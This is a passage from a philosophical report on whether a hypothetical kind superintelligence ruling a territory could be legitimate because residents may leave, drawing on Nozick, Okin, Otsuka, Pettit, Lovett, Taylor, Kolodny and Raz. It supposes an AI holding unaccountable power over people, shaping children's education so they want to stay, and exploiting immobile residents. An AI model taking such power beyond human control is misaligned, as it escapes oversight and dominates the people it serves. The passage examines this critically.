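Nozick's real-world version is a wide range of communities that people may found, join if the members accept them, and leave. He argues that people differ too much for one community to suit them all, giving Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and the Buddha as examples. He adds that even if one kind of society were best for everyone, nobody could design it in advance, so people should try many and abandon the ones they dislike. A superintelligence weakens this second argument, since it might plan a better society than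 a century of trial and error could produce. It would still have to accommodate the differences between people, unless it removed those differences.

Communities in the framework may be as strict as their members like. A kibbutz may insist on equal sharing and refuse to let a member keep her own wages while she stays. Nozick thinks a nation, by contrast, must let people opt out of its redistributive schemes without moving away. He tentatively explains the difference by saying that members of a small community, unlike a nation's citizens, have to face each other's nonconformity every day and might jointly own the community's land.

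By this test a territory of ten million is a nation. Its ruler could not justify taxing residents for hospitals on the grounds that they are free to leave, and would have to let them refuse to pay and still keep their homes. So Nozick, who based his utopia on the freedom to leave, would reject the arrangement in the running example.

Nozick also doubts that exit excuses everything in a small community. It is fairer to tell a newcomer not to join if she dislikes the rules than to tell a lifelong member to leave if she dislikes a change in them. He remarks that friends of liberty never thought America's existence made the practices of Czarist Russia legitimate. He proposes that people stipulate, when they join, that the community will compensate them if it departs from an agreed structure. This helps people who join but not those born there, who had no chance to bargain.

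### Illiberal islands

The political theorist Chandran Kukathas relies on exit more heavily in *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). He argues that a free society is an archipelago of competing and overlapping jurisdictions, with no hierarchy of authority. Norton's *Illiberal groups in a liberal society* (2021) explains that the sea stands for the wider society and the islands for its associations. The society is liberal because people may create islands and move between them, even though life on some islands is thoroughly illiberal. Most liberals consider freedom of association and exit necessary, and Norton observes that Kukathas is unusual in considering them sufficient. Kukathas has some sympathy with anarchism but, according to Mises Review's *The Inviolable Conscience* (2005), does not rule out every role for the state.

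He wants to protect freedom of conscience. When a government reforms a strict religious community, it makes the members live against their beliefs. It forces nobody if it leaves the community alone, provided that dissenters can go.

On Kukathas's theory, the territory might be one of many independent societies, and its neighbours ought to leave it in peace. But their duty not to interfere doesn't give the ruler any rights over the residents. Similarly, outsiders shouldn't break up a chess club, but that doesn't oblige its members to obey the president. To establish that the ruler has a right to govern, Kukathas would need to show that residents who stay have accepted its authority, and that claim faces all the objections to treating residence as consent.

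Several islands acting together can also trap someone. *Thinking About Groups* (2017), an essay on the blog Crooked Timber, describes a hypothetical association that shuns a family and then shuns any white person who refuses to join in. Everyone is only exercising their own freedom of association, yet the result resembles apartheid, and the family has no practical way to escape the power of a group it may never have joined.

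### Who can leave an island

The feminist philosopher Susan Moller Okin objected in *Mistresses of Their Own Destiny* (2002) that the people who most need to leave a group are often the least able to. She was thinking of women in patriarchal religious and cultural communities, where girls often get less schooling than boys, marry young, and grow up believing that women should serve and obey. A woman raised this way may have no money or qualifications, may lose her children if she leaves, and may never seriously consider leaving. She also has less influence within the group than the men, because people who can credibly threaten to leave tend to get more attention.

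The superintelligence treats women fairly, but Okin's point still applies. The residents it serves worst, if there are any, could be people whose schooling has not prepared them to live anywhere else.

People who stay in a strict community may not be stuck there. In earlier work, Okin seemed to want minority communities to reform themselves before they received group rights. The political theorist Bhikhu Parekh replied that this was impractical and dangerous. He wrote that some Muslim girls in France and the Netherlands wore the headscarf freely, partly to reassure their parents and partly to show white boys how they wished to be treated. An outsider who saw only subordination would have misread them. A woman's staying is therefore poor evidence of whether she consents or is trapped.

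Kukathas answers Okin that formal exit is enough to make a woman free to leave, even if she would lose nearly everything she has by leaving. *Exit, freedom, and gender* (Kukathas, 2012) opens with an 1899 letter by Raden Adjeng Kartini, a young Javanese noblewoman. She wrote that she pondered day and night how to escape the strict customs of her country. She thought she could break with the old traditions, but her love for her parents held her back. Kukathas also distrusts the idea of having the state make exit realistic for everyone. The state would have to supervise the schools, marriages and property of every community, and it would probably judge them by the majority's idea of a good life.

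Kartini's letter supports Kukathas up to a point. No government could have paid her to stop loving her parents, and it would be odd to call her their prisoner. But she could consider escape partly because she had attended a Dutch school and had a friend in Holland to write to. Okin is concerned about girls who have neither. Some groups also make leaving harder themselves, for example with a rule that leavers lose their children. Baccarini and Perhat, in *Living According to Conscience*, share Kukathas's wish to protect conscience, but they conclude that a right not to be coerced when one wants to leave is insufficient unless people also have capabilities to leave that they can use.

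Distrust of the state may still be a good reason to leave many communities alone. But it does not help the superintelligence's case, because the superintelligence is the state in its territory. If people should not trust any central power with every child's upbringing, they should not trust the superintelligence with it.

### Fair shares first

Michael Otsuka, a left-libertarian, argues that residence could count as consent if property were distributed differently. Left-libertarians hold that each person owns herself, but that people may own land and other natural resources only on egalitarian terms. Otsuka (2006) says in *How to be a Libertarian without being Inegalitarian* that a person may acquire unowned resources only if she leaves enough for everyone else to acquire an equally advantageous share. Shares are equally advantageous if they let their holders reach the same level of welfare,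 so a disabled person may be due more than a healthy one.

Anyone who refused every government could then withdraw to her own plot and govern it herself, so leaving would no longer be like Hume's passenger jumping into the sea. Otsuka admits that this isn't good enough for many people, since no amount of land would make life alone nearly as good as life in society. They would also need a diverse range of societies to choose from, and the means to flourish in several of them and move easily between them. If they then stayed in one, we could infer that it suited them and that they weren't merely resigned to it.

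This is a big improvement on the simple argument from residence. The man on dialysis would get a larger share than the programmer, perhaps enough to pay for treatment abroad. Otsuka can also explain why a community may treat residence as consent. A householder may admit only guests who accept her rules, and many householders with adjoining estates could jointly do the same for an area the size of Paris. As for the grandchildren, Otsuka thinks a defensible principle of acquisition would make bequests impossible, which suggests that the founders could not give the ruler the land permanently.

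But a very good ruler makes Otsuka's conditions hard to meet. In an online reply to Bertram's (2004) discussion of his book, *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, Otsuka wrote that his thought experiment assumes full compensation for everything people lose by leaving, including social ties. If people live much longer under the superintelligence than anywhere else, it is hard to see what sum would compensate a leaver for the lost years. The residents would have an adequate range of choices only if several other societies were about as good. That would probably take several independent superintelligences, because provinces under a single system would not be enough, however many and varied they were.

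Otsuka accepts that a society could meet his conditions and still be highly illiberal. He imagines an archipelago with more habitable islands than anyone needs and cheap travel between them. A group might found a society there modeled on the court at Versailles and draw lots to decide who will be a duke and who a peasant. Losers who entered the lottery freely would have to accept the result.

Bertram objects that we don't usually hold people to such gambles for life. We let hopeless debtors declare bankruptcy and unhappy couples divorce. Someone who helped found a theocracy when she was young might later lose her faith, and on Otsuka's view the theocracy could legitimately punish her for apostasy. Otsuka answers that laws against permanent commitments protect the poor and powerless, and that among equals people could bind themselves permanently if their consent met a very high standard. Bertram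 replies that even the richest people reason badly. That seems right to me about marriage. Permanent commitments are an even more awkward problem for a theory of legitimacy that begins with the freedom to leave, because Otsuka's equals could sign that freedom away. Nozick thought that a free system would let people sell themselves into slavery.

Bertram (2003), in *Libertarianism without inequality (5)*, noticed that Otsuka gives supranational bodies some authority without consent, because someone has to settle disputes between societies. Otsuka agreed, but said that only extreme practical necessity could replace consent, much as it might justify taking a man's kidney against his will to save millions from a disease. The superintelligence might appeal to such necessity during a plague, but it could hardly do so when deciding which town gets a new hospital.

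### The right to emigrate

Other philosophers ask what a state owes people who want to leave, regardless of what their leaving implies about those who stay. In *The Right to Emigrate*, Sharp (2023) defends that right on grounds of basic rights, freedom of movement and social equality.

People whose state fails to protect their basic rights need to be able to escape. Norwegians' basic rights are secure, but Norway would still wrong them by closing the border, partly because people also need to move around to pursue their plans and relationships. But suppose that Canada justly annexed the United States and then banned emigration. Canadians would have far more room to move than before, yet in one respect the ban would seem just as bad as a ban in the old, smaller Canada. Sharp thinks social equality explains why. Political rule gives some people power over others, even in the best representative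 democracy, and people have a claim not to live as others' inferiors. If they can't make the relationship equal, they may leave it, as someone may divorce a domineering spouse. A real way out also helps those who never use it, because power they can escape puts them in a less inferior position.

The residents of the territory are as well protected as Norwegians, so the case for their right to leave would have to rest largely on equality. Sharp's argument is mainly about unequal power and authority, and the system has all the power and authority. The argument can therefore apply even though no resident rules over any other, and even if a machine can't be anybody's social superior.

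Sharp does not think this makes the freedom to leave a source of authority. He denies that people consent to a state's rule by living there, even if states helped with the costs of leaving, because leaving is always a burden and people have a moral right to stay. He also does not think exit makes up for inequality at home, where people are entitled to live as equals. Exit reduces that inequality but does not remove it, as with voting in a representative democracy. A defender of the superintelligence could therefore use the open border to weaken one objection to its rule, but would need some other basis for its right to rule.

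In *The Right of Exit*, Sam (2021) is more concerned with when a state may limit exit. He imagines a group of rich Texans who renounce their membership of the United States in anger at a new president's taxes. Under international law, they need American agreement to secede with even an inch of Texas, but America must let them emigrate if they claim no land. Sam thinks an inch of soil can't matter so much, because both secession and emigration can let people escape what they owe their compatriots. This may include duties of justice, repayment for their education, and a fair share of the costs of policies they had the opportunity to shape. By threatening to leave, they can also extract concessions from an elected government.

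Buchanan points out that emigrants do not challenge the state's claim to its territory. This explains part of the difference in how emigration and secession are treated, and Sam accepts a moderately broader right to emigrate than to secede. In a later article, *Emigration, Secession, and the Structure of International Taxation*, Sam proposes that states should be able to tax emigrants' worldwide income to recover great losses that their departure unjustly causes. States could restrict emigration itself only if such a tax proved inadequate.

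Sam would give these powers only to legitimate states that respect human rights. A state must be legitimate before it may use them to tax people who leave, so it could not become legitimate merely by letting those people go. His argument would also entitle the superintelligence to collect less from them than a democracy could. The superintelligence's residents never had a chance to shape its policies through a political process, so they would not owe the share of the costs that Sam thinks citizens of a democracy owe.

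### What the territory would need

To apply these theories to our running example, we have to specify what surrounds the territory and on what terms people may go there.

| Theory | How many communities | Who enforces exit | What leavers take | What children are taught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick | Many kinds, and freedom to found more | A central authority with the powers of a minimal state | Unsettled: they may owe debts, or have contracted for compensation | What other communities exist |
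| Kukathas | Many, with overlapping jurisdictions | A state with a very limited role | Whatever the community's rules allow | Whatever the community chooses |
| Otsuka | A full range of small, self-governing societies | Bodies that settle disputes between societies | A fair share of resources and compensation for the costs of leaving | Enough to make their own choice as adults |
| Sharp | At least one decent destination each, preferably several | States acting together | Help with moving and a right to return, though the very rich may owe an exit tax | No separate rule |

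Enforcement is the hardest of these to arrange. Nozick wants a central authority to stop communities from invading one another and to protect each person's right to leave, but he sets aside the problem of controlling an authority strong enough to do this. People could leave any community but not the authority itself. If the superintelligence were that authority, residents would have only its promise that the border would stay open. If an alliance of foreign states were the authority, it would have to be strong enough to make the superintelligence comply. The superintelligence would then be accountable to those states, though not to its own residents.

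It would be easier for the superintelligence to improve what leavers take with them. Under Kukathas's theory, a community that holds all its property in common, as Hutterite colonies do, could send a leaver away with almost nothing. The superintelligence could buy a leaver's house at a fair price, pay for her journey and teach her the language of her new home. It could also promise to take her back, which Sharp recommends because leavers then keep their connection to the people and places they love. This promise might matter more than money to the retired man on dialysis, who could try a foreign clinic for a few months without giving up his own.

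Children raise the problem that Nozick's model avoided by stipulation. He recognises that a community may not want its young people to hear about a sexually freer one a hundred miles away, but he thinks they must somehow learn what the alternatives are. Okin's argument implies that they need more than information, since a girl can know about other ways to live and still believe they are not for people like her. A superintelligent teacher could describe every foreign country accurately, encourage every girl, and still bring up children who wanted to live only under its rule, because it would choose the stories they heard and what they were praised for. Parents could guard against this by sending their children to schools the system did not run, but opening such schools would require its permission.

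## Whether exit protects people from domination

In the standing example, parents could open their own schools only if the ruler let them, and residents can leave only if the ruler keeps the border open. A kind ruler might never refuse. But Philip Pettit thinks that people who need such permission are dominated, and so unfree, even if they always get it. He also thinks that a state that dominates its citizens cannot be legitimate. On this view, unlike in the argument from consent, the freedom to leave has to take residents out of the ruler's power, or at least weaken that power enough that they are no longer dominated.

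### Doors and doorkeepers

Isaiah Berlin, a twentieth-century philosopher of liberty, compared the options in a choice to doors. In his view, a person chooses freely if other people have left all the doors open, including those she has no wish to use. If only the door she wanted had to be open, a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit, in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, agrees but adds that nobody else may have the power to shut a door. If a doorkeeper can turn her away whenever he likes, she gets through only because he lets her.

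Pettit's full formula for when an agent dominates a person in a choice has five parts, and each can vary. Suppose a resident wants to publish a pamphlet against the superintelligence, which has never stopped anyone from publishing.

1. Domination is a matter of degree. One thing that affects the degree is how congenial the agent finds intrusion, so a ruler that hated censorship would dominate her somewhat less than one that didn't mind it.
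2. The ability to interfere may be temporary or lasting. A mugger has it for a minute in an alley, while this ruler has it permanently.
3. The agent need not use the ability. The ruler controls what she publishes even while it stands by and lets her print.
4. Interference can take several forms. The ruler could block the pamphlet, attach a fine to it, or mislead her about it, for instance by convincing her that nobody would read it.
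5. The agent must be able to interfere at its own discretion, which means with little or no difficulty or danger to itself.

An open border mainly affects the last of these. If censoring her would drive away people the ruler needed, the ruler could no longer censor her without risk. The border might also shorten the time she is under the ruler's power, since she could go abroad and publish there.

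Pettit thinks some dominated choices matter more than others. He counts a person as free if she has a wide enough range of undominated choices and strong enough safeguards for them, equally with others. As a rough test, she should be able to look others in the eye without good reason for fear or deference. A resident who feared nothing would fail this test if someone could ruin her at will, because she would still have good reason to be afraid.

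### The kindly master

In the standard example of domination, which comes from Roman writers, a slave with a kindly master may do as he likes, but only while the master remains willing. Pettit finds the same dependence in a wife whose husband has legal powers she lacks, and in an employee whom the firm can sack at will. The wife is still dependent even if her husband wishes he didn't have those powers.

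*The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (Pettit, 2019) extends the point to whole societies with an episode from before the American Revolution. In 1766 the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on printed paper, after the colonists complained. At the same time it passed the Declaratory Act, which claimed full power to make laws binding the colonists. This claim enraged them even though they had got the repeal they asked for, because it left them with only Parliament's mildness to rely on. Residents are in much the same position when the superintelligence moves a bus depot after receiving a few letters.

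A defender might reply that the superintelligence is better than a kindly master because its kindness would last. Pettit considers such a ruler when he distinguishes a merely benevolent despot, who may treat people well because he happens to want a good name in history, from a virtuous one, who would treat them well even without that motive. He thinks the virtuous despot's subjects still depend on his will, because virtuous people can become corrupt or fail to act on their principles. He admits that this argument would fail for rulers who could not lose their virtue or act against it, but he calls that supposition fantastical.

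The idea of a ruler that cannot go wrong is less far-fetched for a machine than for a person, although the philosopher Robert Sparrow has applied Pettit's objection to benevolent AI. In this report's main example, the ruler never goes wrong, but it may still be able to. If it is, the residents depend on its will as a slave depends on his master's.

Pettit also discusses a robot that has no will of its own and does whatever citizens might wish. He dismisses it partly because it could not update the law as technology changed and people came to see their interests differently. A superintelligence presumably could. His other reason, which is harder to answer, is that unless people can decide whether to keep the robot, later generations live under the will of those who installed it. The grandchildren in the territory cannot decide whether to keep the superintelligence, and each of them can only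 leave.

### Control, consent and leaving

Pettit calls a state legitimate if the way it exercises its monopoly of power over its more or less permanent residents is morally justified, which is slightly different from having a full right to rule. He does not derive a duty to obey the law from legitimacy. He thinks people should generally obey fair laws whoever makes them, and that if the state is legitimate, they should also oppose its laws only from within the system. So the woman in the smoky valley may well have to put out her fire even if the superintelligence is illegitimate. But in that case, she and her neighbours may try to replace it, provided that the attempt would not do too much damage.

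On Pettit's theory, power is legitimate when the people subject to it share equally in controlling it. He starts from a private arrangement in which someone who spends too much on impulsive weekend trips gives a friend his passport and tells her to return it only with a week's notice. If he begs for it on Friday and she refuses, she interferes with him but does not dominate him, because she is acting on terms he set.

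No citizen can set the state's terms alone, since the state governs everyone else too. Pettit therefore looks for a system of influence that all citizens can access equally and that constrains the state in ways they can all accept. He uses what he calls the tough-luck test to judge whether the constraints are strong enough. If a zoning decision lowers the value of a woman's house, she should be able to see it as bad luck, like a natural accident, and have no reason to resent it as the act of a hostile will.

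On Pettit's account, the superintelligence can dominate people even though it bears nobody any ill will. He imagines a committee that decides everything on grounds that all the citizens recognise as relevant. They could not complain about the content of its decisions, but they could complain about its power, because nothing forces it to decide in this way. He would add elections, courts, auditors and public protest until the committee could hardly do otherwise. The ten million are in the position of the citizens before those checks are added.

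He discusses consent as a rival way of making a state's power acceptable, but doubts that consent at the outset could do it. In ancient Rome, a foreigner might agree to become a slave in order to live there, but he would still have a master. Similarly, the programmer freely declares that she accepts the superintelligence's authority, even though she has a good job waiting abroad. Her declaration might bind her, as van der Vossen argued, and still leave her dominated.

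Pettit is more generous to the idea that people consent by staying when they could leave for a state that is not similarly objectionable. He says it might work in principle, as it might in a labour market where workers could easily change jobs, but he considers it "utterly infeasible in practice". Every state has to control its borders and no stateless land is left, so permission to leave one country does not guarantee a way into another. And if every state dominated its people, those who moved freely between states would still be dominated.

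Although exit is infeasible in the present world, a defender of the superintelligence's rule can change the example. Suppose that well-run democracies surround the territory and have promised to admit anyone who comes. Pettit seems to support the defender here when he says that, in a sense, a state does not impose its monopoly of power on foreign residents, since they are formally free to leave if they are citizens of another country. If every resident of the territory were also a citizen of another country, perhaps the superintelligence would not impose its monopoly on any of them.

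Moving would still be hard, and Pettit thinks this difficulty gives a state an advantage over its residents, just as the difficulty of changing jobs gives an employer an advantage over workers. Otsuka's conditions seemed to require several superintelligences, so that people who left one would have somewhere comparably good to go. But second passports from these other superintelligences would not help, because on Pettit's view a resident who moved from one to another would only be changing masters.

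Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes three powers by which a state can dominate its people. It may be able to force them to live within its borders, which he calls corralling. It may be able to single some of them out, treating like cases differently. Or it may be able to impose whatever laws it likes, as long as they apply to everyone alike. An open border addresses only corralling, and in the running example it fails to do even that. Pettit wants the citizens themselves to uphold a constitutional rule against fencing people in, but this border is open because the ruler leaves it open, so the ruler still controls whether people can leave.

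### The price of leaving

Frank Lovett, another theorist in the same republican tradition, holds in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010) that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has more power than they do and can use it arbitrarily. The harder it is for them to leave, the more dependent they are. Making exit easier therefore reduces domination, even if the ruler stays as powerful and unaccountable as before. Lovett was mainly interested in the economy, as Taylor points out in *Exit Left* (2017), but the idea extends easily to leaving a territory.

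The better a ruler governs, the more it can worsen a resident's life before she would do better to leave, if her prospects abroad and the difficulty of moving stay the same. Suppose, using invented numbers, that her life in the territory is worth 100 to her, a life abroad would be worth 70, and moving would reduce that by 10. Leaving would give her 60, so the ruler can make her life worse by 40 before she would do better to go. If the ruler governs so well that her life inside is worth 1,000, leaving would still give her 60, so the ruler can make her life worse by 940. The ruler's margin is the value of her life inside, minus the value of her life abroad, plus the loss from moving.

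| Invented case | Life inside | Life outside | Cost of moving | Ruler's margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary resident | 100 | 70 | 10 | 40 |
| The same resident under a much better ruler | 1,000 | 70 | 10 | 940 |
| The same again, with a free move | 1,000 | 70 | 0 | 930 |
| Young programmer | 100 | 90 | 5 | 15 |
| Man on dialysis | 100 | 20 | 15 | 95 |

Paying for the resident's move reduces the margin only from 940 to 930. Little besides a better life abroad would reduce it much further, and the ruler may be unable to provide that.

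She can be well off even when the margin is wide. The ruler could take 800 from her and still leave her with twice what she started with. But leaving guarantees her only 60 under either ruler. Everything above that, which is nearly all the good the better ruler does her, lasts only as long as the ruler chooses to provide it. Someone who cares only about results will think she has done well. But on Lovett's account she has become more dependent, and if the ruler's power is arbitrary, she is more dominated than before.

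A ruler could increase its domination of people even by curing their diseases. A patient who gets a life-saving drug from the only person able to make it is in that person's power. She would be foolish to refuse the drug for that reason, but she could reasonably want a contract.

Even the guarantee of 60 holds only if she can leave in time. Moving lets her escape a slow decline but not a sudden arrest. If the ruler closes the border before she leaves, she has no guarantee at all.

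The open border protects the least mobile residents much better when something else already prevents the ruler from discriminating against them. If the ruler must treat everyone alike and wants to keep the programmer, it cannot make anybody's life worse by more than 15, so her mobility also protects the man on dialysis. But if it may single people out, it can leave her alone and take 95 from him, and neither of them will go. A human government would struggle to work out how much each of ten million residents would put up with before leaving, but a superintelligence that knew everybody's savings, relatives and medical records might do it quite accurately.

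### Leaving and complaining

Exit might also protect people by making a ruler listen to them. The economist Albert Hirschman studied this connection in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Taylor finds two theses in the book, and he thinks readers mostly remember only one of them.

The familiar thesis is that exit weakens voice, because the people who care most about quality would be the most effective complainers but are also the first to leave when a service gets worse. Hirschman's example was American schools. Parents who care a lot about education move their children to private schools, and the public schools lose the people who would have fought hardest to improve them. Because private schools charge fees, these parents also tend to be richer than the ones who remain. Some members of the Black Power movement saw a similar effect in desegregation, which let educated black families move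 out of the ghetto and deprived their old neighbourhoods of their most active residents.

Hirschman also argued, less famously, that the possibility of leaving strengthens voice if the threat is credible. A husband is more likely to listen to his wife's complaints if he knows that she could divorce him and manage on her own. She may never have to leave, or even mention leaving, as long as they both know that she could.

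Which effect is larger is partly an empirical question, but Taylor, in *Republicanism and Markets*, predicts that as exit becomes easier, the most vulnerable people do worse at first, because the better-off leave and stop complaining on everyone's behalf. If exit becomes easier still, the most vulnerable do better, because they too can leave or plausibly threaten to. Taylor gives the example of no-fault divorce, which lets either spouse end a marriage without proving misconduct. It helped many wives, but he cites some evidence that it hurt mothers who stayed at home, since a husband could now threaten to leave a wife who had no income.

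Taylor therefore wants governments to fund exit through measures such as women's shelters, job retraining, a basic income and relocation vouchers. He prefers this to strengthening voice directly, for instance by giving officials more power to regulate employers, because officials can abuse their discretion. But he concedes that easier exit cannot protect everyone, even within a family. Young children cannot sensibly decide to leave, and some frail elderly parents have nowhere else to go, so the law has to protect them in other ways.

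If the programmer emigrates, the man on dialysis may lose an ally who would have written to the ruler about delays at the clinic. A relocation voucher would let him follow her only if a foreign hospital would treat him.

### Competition in place of votes

Taylor thinks that under the right conditions exit can largely replace voice, not just support it. In Pettit's variant of the passport case, a man who drinks too much gives someone the key to his alcohol cupboard. Taylor asks what would happen if many people offered to keep such keys, at different prices and with different degrees of strictness. The man would hardly need to give instructions, because he could pick the keeper who suited him and switch if she proved careless. Keepers would have to serve their clients well to stay in business.

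Taylor applies this to government using the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model. In the model, many towns offer different mixes of public services at different tax rates, and people know what every town offers and can move without cost. If a town's officials demand bribes or its police harass a minority, residents leave and take their taxes with them. In one version, entrepreneurs set up the towns for profit and hire managers to run them, and residents don't vote on anything.

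Taylor argues that this arrangement meets Pettit's own conditions for popular control, although it sounds like the opposite of what Pettit wants. Each person has individual control, since she can change her government by moving, without anyone's agreement. Her control does not depend on the officials' goodwill, because the town cannot survive without taxpayers. And if no town suits her perfectly, she can put that down to tough luck. Taylor also quotes Pettit's remark, made in another context, that people who could set an arrangement aside at will would have "a certain sort of control" over it even without a voice in it.

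In an earlier book, Pettit rejected a general right of exit from the state because he thought it would put the state at the mercy of individual whim. Taylor answers that federations let people move freely between provinces and still make and enforce laws. Richard Dagger, a republican, has a different objection. He thinks highly mobile people come to shop for cities as they shop for clothes and lose the attachments that self-government depends on. His objection partly resembles Lazar's complaint about take-it-or-leave-it terms.

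Taylor doesn't think the model closely describes actual countries, or even actual towns. Moving is never free, and founding a new city is far harder than opening a new shop. He thinks exit works best between neighbourhoods and is far less effective between nations, because emigration is too difficult and expensive for nearly everyone except the rich and large companies. Vouchers cannot fix this, at least for now, so national governments still need elections and constitutional checks. Competition between towns depends on these too, because a national government has to guarantee free movement, help poor people move and make each town rely on its own taxes.

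That concession matters a lot here because the territory is the size of a country. If the superintelligence divided it into a thousand competing towns, the competition would protect residents well from a bad town manager, but not from the superintelligence, which would set the rules of the competition.

### A ruler with nothing to lose

Taylor says that exit restrains power only if the law allows people to leave, they can afford to, and their leaving harms whoever might abuse the power. Legal permission and enough money allow a person to escape, but they give a ruler no reason to improve its treatment of those who stay unless it loses something when others leave.

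Human rulers usually lose something when people leave, but Taylor describes an exception. A town government funded by central grants has little reason to attend to its residents, because their departure doesn't affect its budget. He suggests that the central government could restore the incentive by tying each town's grant to its population. A superintelligence with its own power stations and robots would be in the same position as the subsidised town, but there would be no higher government to restore the incentive. Departures would leave it with the same resources and fewer people to look after.

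In the invented example, a human government that needed the resident's taxes would try not to make her life worse by more than the margin of 40, because she would then leave. A ruler that does not need her has no such reason to limit the harm. She can still leave and have her 60, which may be worth a great deal to her, but her neighbours who cannot leave gain nothing from her ability to do so.

A kind ruler would still pay attention to departures. Hirschman thought that managers learn of their failings partly by losing customers, and a superintelligence that cared about the residents would want to know why 50,000 of them had left in a year. But it would be responding out of concern for them, not because the departures put it under pressure, and a good survey might have had the same effect. On Pettit's view, the people who stayed would be no less dependent on its goodwill than before.

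Lovett's theory is more favourable than Pettit's to exit that lets people escape without disciplining the ruler, because it counts easy exit as a reduction in dependence whether or not the ruler minds people leaving. For Lovett, the good job waiting for the programmer abroad makes her less dominated even while she stays. By Pettit's formula, the job helps her much less, because the ruler can still interfere with her without risk to itself until she leaves.

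### Unfreedom or inferiority

Niko Kolodny, in *The Pecking Order* (2023), argues that theorists like Pettit have misidentified what is wrong with having a master. As Pettit reports Kolodny's view, people object to being set beneath another person, as in slavery or a caste system, rather than to being exposed to another's will. Kolodny calls this subordination. It can arise because someone has power over you, has more power than you do over third parties, or gets more regard from others without good reason. It also has to show in how people behave or feel. The stronger person uses or welcomes the power, or the weaker one submits to it, perhaps by feeling grateful that the other has not used it.

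Kolodny thinks Pettit's complaint proves too much. If it is bad that a benevolent ruler could harm you, it should be equally bad that your fellow citizens could harm you if they banded together. Everyone would then be dominated all the time, and a people strong enough to control its government would just be a new master. Pettit replies by distinguishing an agent that already has power over you from the possibility that one might form. Hostile customers in a café dominate a newcomer if each knows that the others would back him up, but not if they are strangers who might join forces. Similarly, drivers all follow the rules of the road but have no means of acting together against cyclists. Voters can dismiss a government because the constitution gives them a procedure for doing so, but it need not give them one for persecuting a neighbour.

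This reply seems good, and its distinction counts against the superintelligence, which is a single agent that already has the power to interfere in any resident's life and knows that it does.

Pettit then illustrates the difference between the complaints with a couple from Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives Torvald power over his wife, Nora. Suppose that he feels only goodwill towards her and even regrets his power. Pettit thinks that this would solve Nora's problem if it were subordination, since Torvald neither uses nor welcomes his position. But she would still depend on his will, and only a change in the law could alter that. Kolodny also wants laws to protect wives and employees, so he and Pettit may agree about what should happen to Nora, but they disagree about whether a good enough husband could make legal protection unnecessary.

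The freedom to leave has a clearer role in Kolodny's theory than in Pettit's. Kolodny thinks that unequal power is less bad, or not bad at all, when something tempers it, and that being able to escape easily can temper it even if the stronger party loses nothing when the weaker one leaves. So a ruler that didn't care whether people left could still make their inferiority less objectionable by letting them leave easily. But Kolodny doubts that leaving a state is ever easy enough, because moving is hard and the leaver almost always ends up under another state. He relies instead on conditions such as officials using their power only for impersonal reasons and having to answer to citizens for how they use it.

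Kolodny's theory may not apply to the superintelligence. He holds that only natural persons can be one another's superiors, and that ranking a person below a collective body such as a state is a category mistake. If the same is true of machines, and no group of people controls the system, then the residents are not subordinate to anyone and the open border has no inferiority to temper. That conclusion is uncertain, because a system that people talked to every day, thanked for its mercies and tried to please would be more like a king than a government department, and they might well feel beneath it. In that case, the open border would make the relationship less demeaning for those who could easily leave.

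Pettit's complaint applies to any ruler that understands people's choices and can interfere with them at will. Exit protects a person from this domination once she has left for a country where nobody dominates her and the ruler cannot reach her. It partly protects people who stay if the ruler needs them. It does not protect the man on dialysis, because he cannot leave and the superintelligence does not need him.

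## Whether kindness and competence are enough

Since the open border does so little for people like the man on dialysis, a defender of the superintelligence might stop relying on the freedom to leave. She could argue that a ruler this kind and competent has a right to govern everyone it serves, whether or not they agreed to its rule or can control it. If she is right, the freedom to leave may still be good for the residents, but the ruler's legitimacy does not depend on it.

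### Authority as a service

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz developed the best-known theory of this kind, the "service conception", on which authorities are justified by helping people do what they already have good reason to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his central principle, the normal justification thesis. Roughly, one person normally has authority over another if the other is likely to act better on her own reasons by treating that person's directives as binding than by deciding for herself.

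The woman in the smoky valley already has reason to spare her neighbours' lungs and to keep warm. She can't know whether one more fire will do harm tonight, because that depends on the wind and on how many other people light theirs. Suppose she would make the wrong choice on forty nights each winter if she decided for herself, and on two if she always followed the ruler's instructions. Raz would then say that a ban gives her a duty to put out her fire. He would also say that she should stop weighing the matter once the ruler has announced the ban, because overriding it whenever she disagrees would bring back most of the forty mistakes. He makes an exception for clear errors, such as a ban that would leave her to freeze.

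Kirby (2017), in *The Service Conception*, sets out two further conditions. A ruler must base its directives on reasons that its subjects already have, so a ban meant only to give the ruler's cameras a better view would not bind anyone. Getting the decision right must also matter more than letting people make it themselves. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia, a team of government psychologists could choose better friends for a man called Alf than he would, but he should probably go on choosing them himself.

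Raz doubted that states have as much authority as they claim, because his test applies separately to each person and each subject. If a farmer knows more about her soil than the ministry does, she need not defer to it about soil. But a superintelligence would know more than the farmer, so the same test would give it authority over nearly everybody about nearly everything, apart from choices like Alf's.

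Critics complained that the theory overlooks any special bond between rulers and the people they rule. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz considers whether consent or membership of a community could create such a bond. Kirby explains that Raz gives consent only a marginal role. It can make a regime legitimate if the regime would otherwise fall just short, but it can't justify an authority that serves its subjects badly. The system in the standing example doesn't fall short, so on this view it wouldn't need the residents' consent to be legitimate.

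A right of exit could still matter to the theory. Perhaps people should choose for themselves where to live, and under which ruler, even if they choose badly. In that case an order to stay would not bind the programmer, however much worse her life would be abroad. Her freedom to leave would limit the ruler's authority without being the source of it.

The freedom to leave could also help people judge whether a superintelligence governs well. Raz came to think that the legitimacy of an authority "must be knowable to its subjects", since people who can't tell which authorities are good will follow good ones only by luck. Kirby finds Raz inconsistent about whether subjects must actually believe that the authority meets his conditions, and Placani, in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, criticises the theory because of the knowability requirement. If that requirement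 holds, a superintelligence could serve people perfectly and still lack authority over them because they had no way of knowing how well it served them. In the human-governed variant, an open border gives them a way, since people who have lived on both sides can compare the hospitals, and if most of those who leave come back, that suggests the system governs well. In the single-ruler variant, people have no other ruler to compare it with.

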